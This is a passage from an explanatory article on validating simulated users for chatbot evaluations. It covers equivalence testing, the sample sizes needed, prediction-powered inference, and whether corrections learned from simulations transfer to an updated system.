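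The same mathematics may be more useful for correcting an automatic grader's scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* applies it to AI evaluations in which an automatic metric scores every output and people score a few. A grader reads the actual conversation, so it can predict a person's score much better than a simulator can predict how a real user's conversation will go. In *VERA-MH*, agreement between the grading model and clinicians was 0.77. If the correlation between their scores were as high, each human judgment combined with the grader's scores would be as informative as about two and a half human judgments alone. This would not correct errors in how the simulated users behave.

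### A validation procedure

An evaluator who wants to rely on simulated users for a failure rate could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the claim, the groups it covers and the largest error that would leave the decision unchanged. This error is the tolerance.
2. Fix the simulator's model, prompt and settings. *The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models* generated 252 configurations of simulated samples for one case study. Anyone who tries that many and reports the best match will overstate the simulator's accuracy, unless they test it again on new people.
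3. Recruit people at random within each group that matters, and give them the same system and tasks as the simulated users.
4. Run the simulator several times with each person's profile, and calculate the difference between the simulated and real failure rates in each group.
5. Test whether each difference is within the tolerance.
6. Correct the estimates with the human data, then weight the groups by their shares of the population.
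7. Repeat the comparison when the simulator, the system or the population changes.

Step 5 calls for an equivalence test. The usual significance test asks whether a difference could be zero, and a small study can easily fail to find a difference that is large. An equivalence test asks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the tolerance. Zerhoudi uses three verdicts: supported if the interval is entirely inside the tolerance, contradicted if it is entirely outside, and unresolved if it crosses the boundary. In these invented examples, the real failure rate is about 10% and the tolerance is 3 points:

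| People | Simulated minus real rate | 95% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −5 points | −13.3 to 3.3 | No | Unresolved |
| 1,500 | −5 points | −6.5 to −3.5 | Yes | Contradicted |
| 1,500 | 0.5 points | −1.0 to 2.0 | No | Supported |
| 6,000 | −2 points | −2.8 to −1.2 | Yes | Supported |

A developer who looked only for a significant difference would accept the simulator in the first row, although its error could be as large as 13 points, and reject the one in the last row, whose error is small enough for the purpose. The developer has to base the tolerance on the decision, not the data, because if a noisier human sample justified a wider tolerance, recruiting fewer people would make a simulator easier to validate.

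The main cost is the number of people. To estimate a failure rate of about 10% within ±3 points, the evaluator needs

n = 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² ≈ 384

people in each group, or about 1,540 for four groups. With the best weight and a large simulation, a correlation of 0.2 would reduce the 384 to about 369, while a correlation of 0.8 would reduce it to about 138.

Showing that the simulator is equivalent takes even more people. With 384 people, the interval fits within a 3-point tolerance only if the observed difference is almost zero. The evaluator needs about 1,050 people per group for an 80% chance of a "supported" verdict, even when the simulator is perfect. Unresolved verdicts are therefore likely to be common. In Zerhoudi's study, they made up 48% of the comparisons between countries, even with a 10-point tolerance.

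Few developers will pay to validate a simulator for every group and every failure. Once they have recruited 384 people from a group, they can estimate the failure rate for that group directly, without proving that simulated users are equivalent to real ones. Validating the simulator is worth the extra cost mainly if they can reuse it without a new human sample.

### Whether the correction transfers to a new system

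Suppose the developer has found that the chatbot's failure rate is 1.2 percentage points higher with real users than with simulated ones, then updates the chatbot to handle unclear messages better. The failure rate with older, infrequent internet users falls from 10% to 5%, and the true overall rate falls from 3.6% to 2.4%. The simulated users never wrote unclear messages, so their failure rate stays at 2.4%. If the developer adds the old 1.2-point correction, the estimate is still 3.6%, and the update appears to have had no effect.

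Persson and colleagues, who work at Spotify, set out two conditions under which a correction learned from earlier experiments gives the right effect for a new one:

- **Surrogacy:** Once the evaluator knows a person's profile and simulated outcome, knowing which system the person used doesn't help to predict the real outcome.
- **Comparability:** The relationship between simulated and real outcomes is the same in the new simulation as in the human data used to learn the correction.

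The update breaks surrogacy because it changes real outcomes without changing simulated ones. These conditions are weaker than requiring simulated users to behave like people. A simulator could be wrong about the level of every outcome and still be useful if its errors were predictable. In an archive of experiments from the website Upworthy, the uncorrected simulation recovered 39% of the effect on people, and a flexible correction recovered the rest.

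A developer can test surrogacy on past systems by learning the correction from some of the human data, then checking on the rest whether the average remaining error is zero for each system. A clear failure shows that the correction is unreliable, but a correction that passes may still fail on the next system if that system differs in a way that no earlier one did. Persson and colleagues point out that the assumptions are hardest to justify where simulation could help most.

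Some evidence suggests that corrections transfer between populations. Zerhoudi calculated the average error for each survey question in seven countries and subtracted it from the simulated answers for five others. Their average error fell from 0.194 to 0.129, on a scale from 0 to 1, but subtracting corrections that belonged to other questions raised the error to 0.246. Similarly, a correction measured with one group of a chatbot's users might help with another group, but one measured on a different task could make the results less accurate. Zerhoudi warns that whether a simulator's bias is stable across systems needs to be tested separately.

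The bias may not be stable. In customer-service experiments by Seshadri and colleagues, simulated users understated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. An improved agent that finds the hard tasks only moderately difficult could therefore change the size of the bias and perhaps its direction. Zhou and colleagues conclude that success with a simulator shows only that an agent can handle that simulator.

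Training a simulator on chat logs can make the transfer worse. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) examines simulators trained on conversations labelled after they ended. Such labels partly describe how the chatbot in the logs behaved. For example, users may have become frustrated because that chatbot kept misunderstanding them. A simulator trained to play a "frustrated user" may then show frustration from the start, even with a new chatbot that understands everything.

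The safest approach is to collect some new human data for each major release. If the same people use both the old and the new version, in random order, differences between people cancel out. The developer can then apply prediction-powered inference to the change in each person's outcome, and the gain from adding simulated users depends on how well the simulator predicts those changes. Chen, Guo and Li note that the correlation between predicted and actual changes can be much higher or lower than the correlations for the two versions separately, so the developer has to measure it in a pilot before deciding how many people to recruit.
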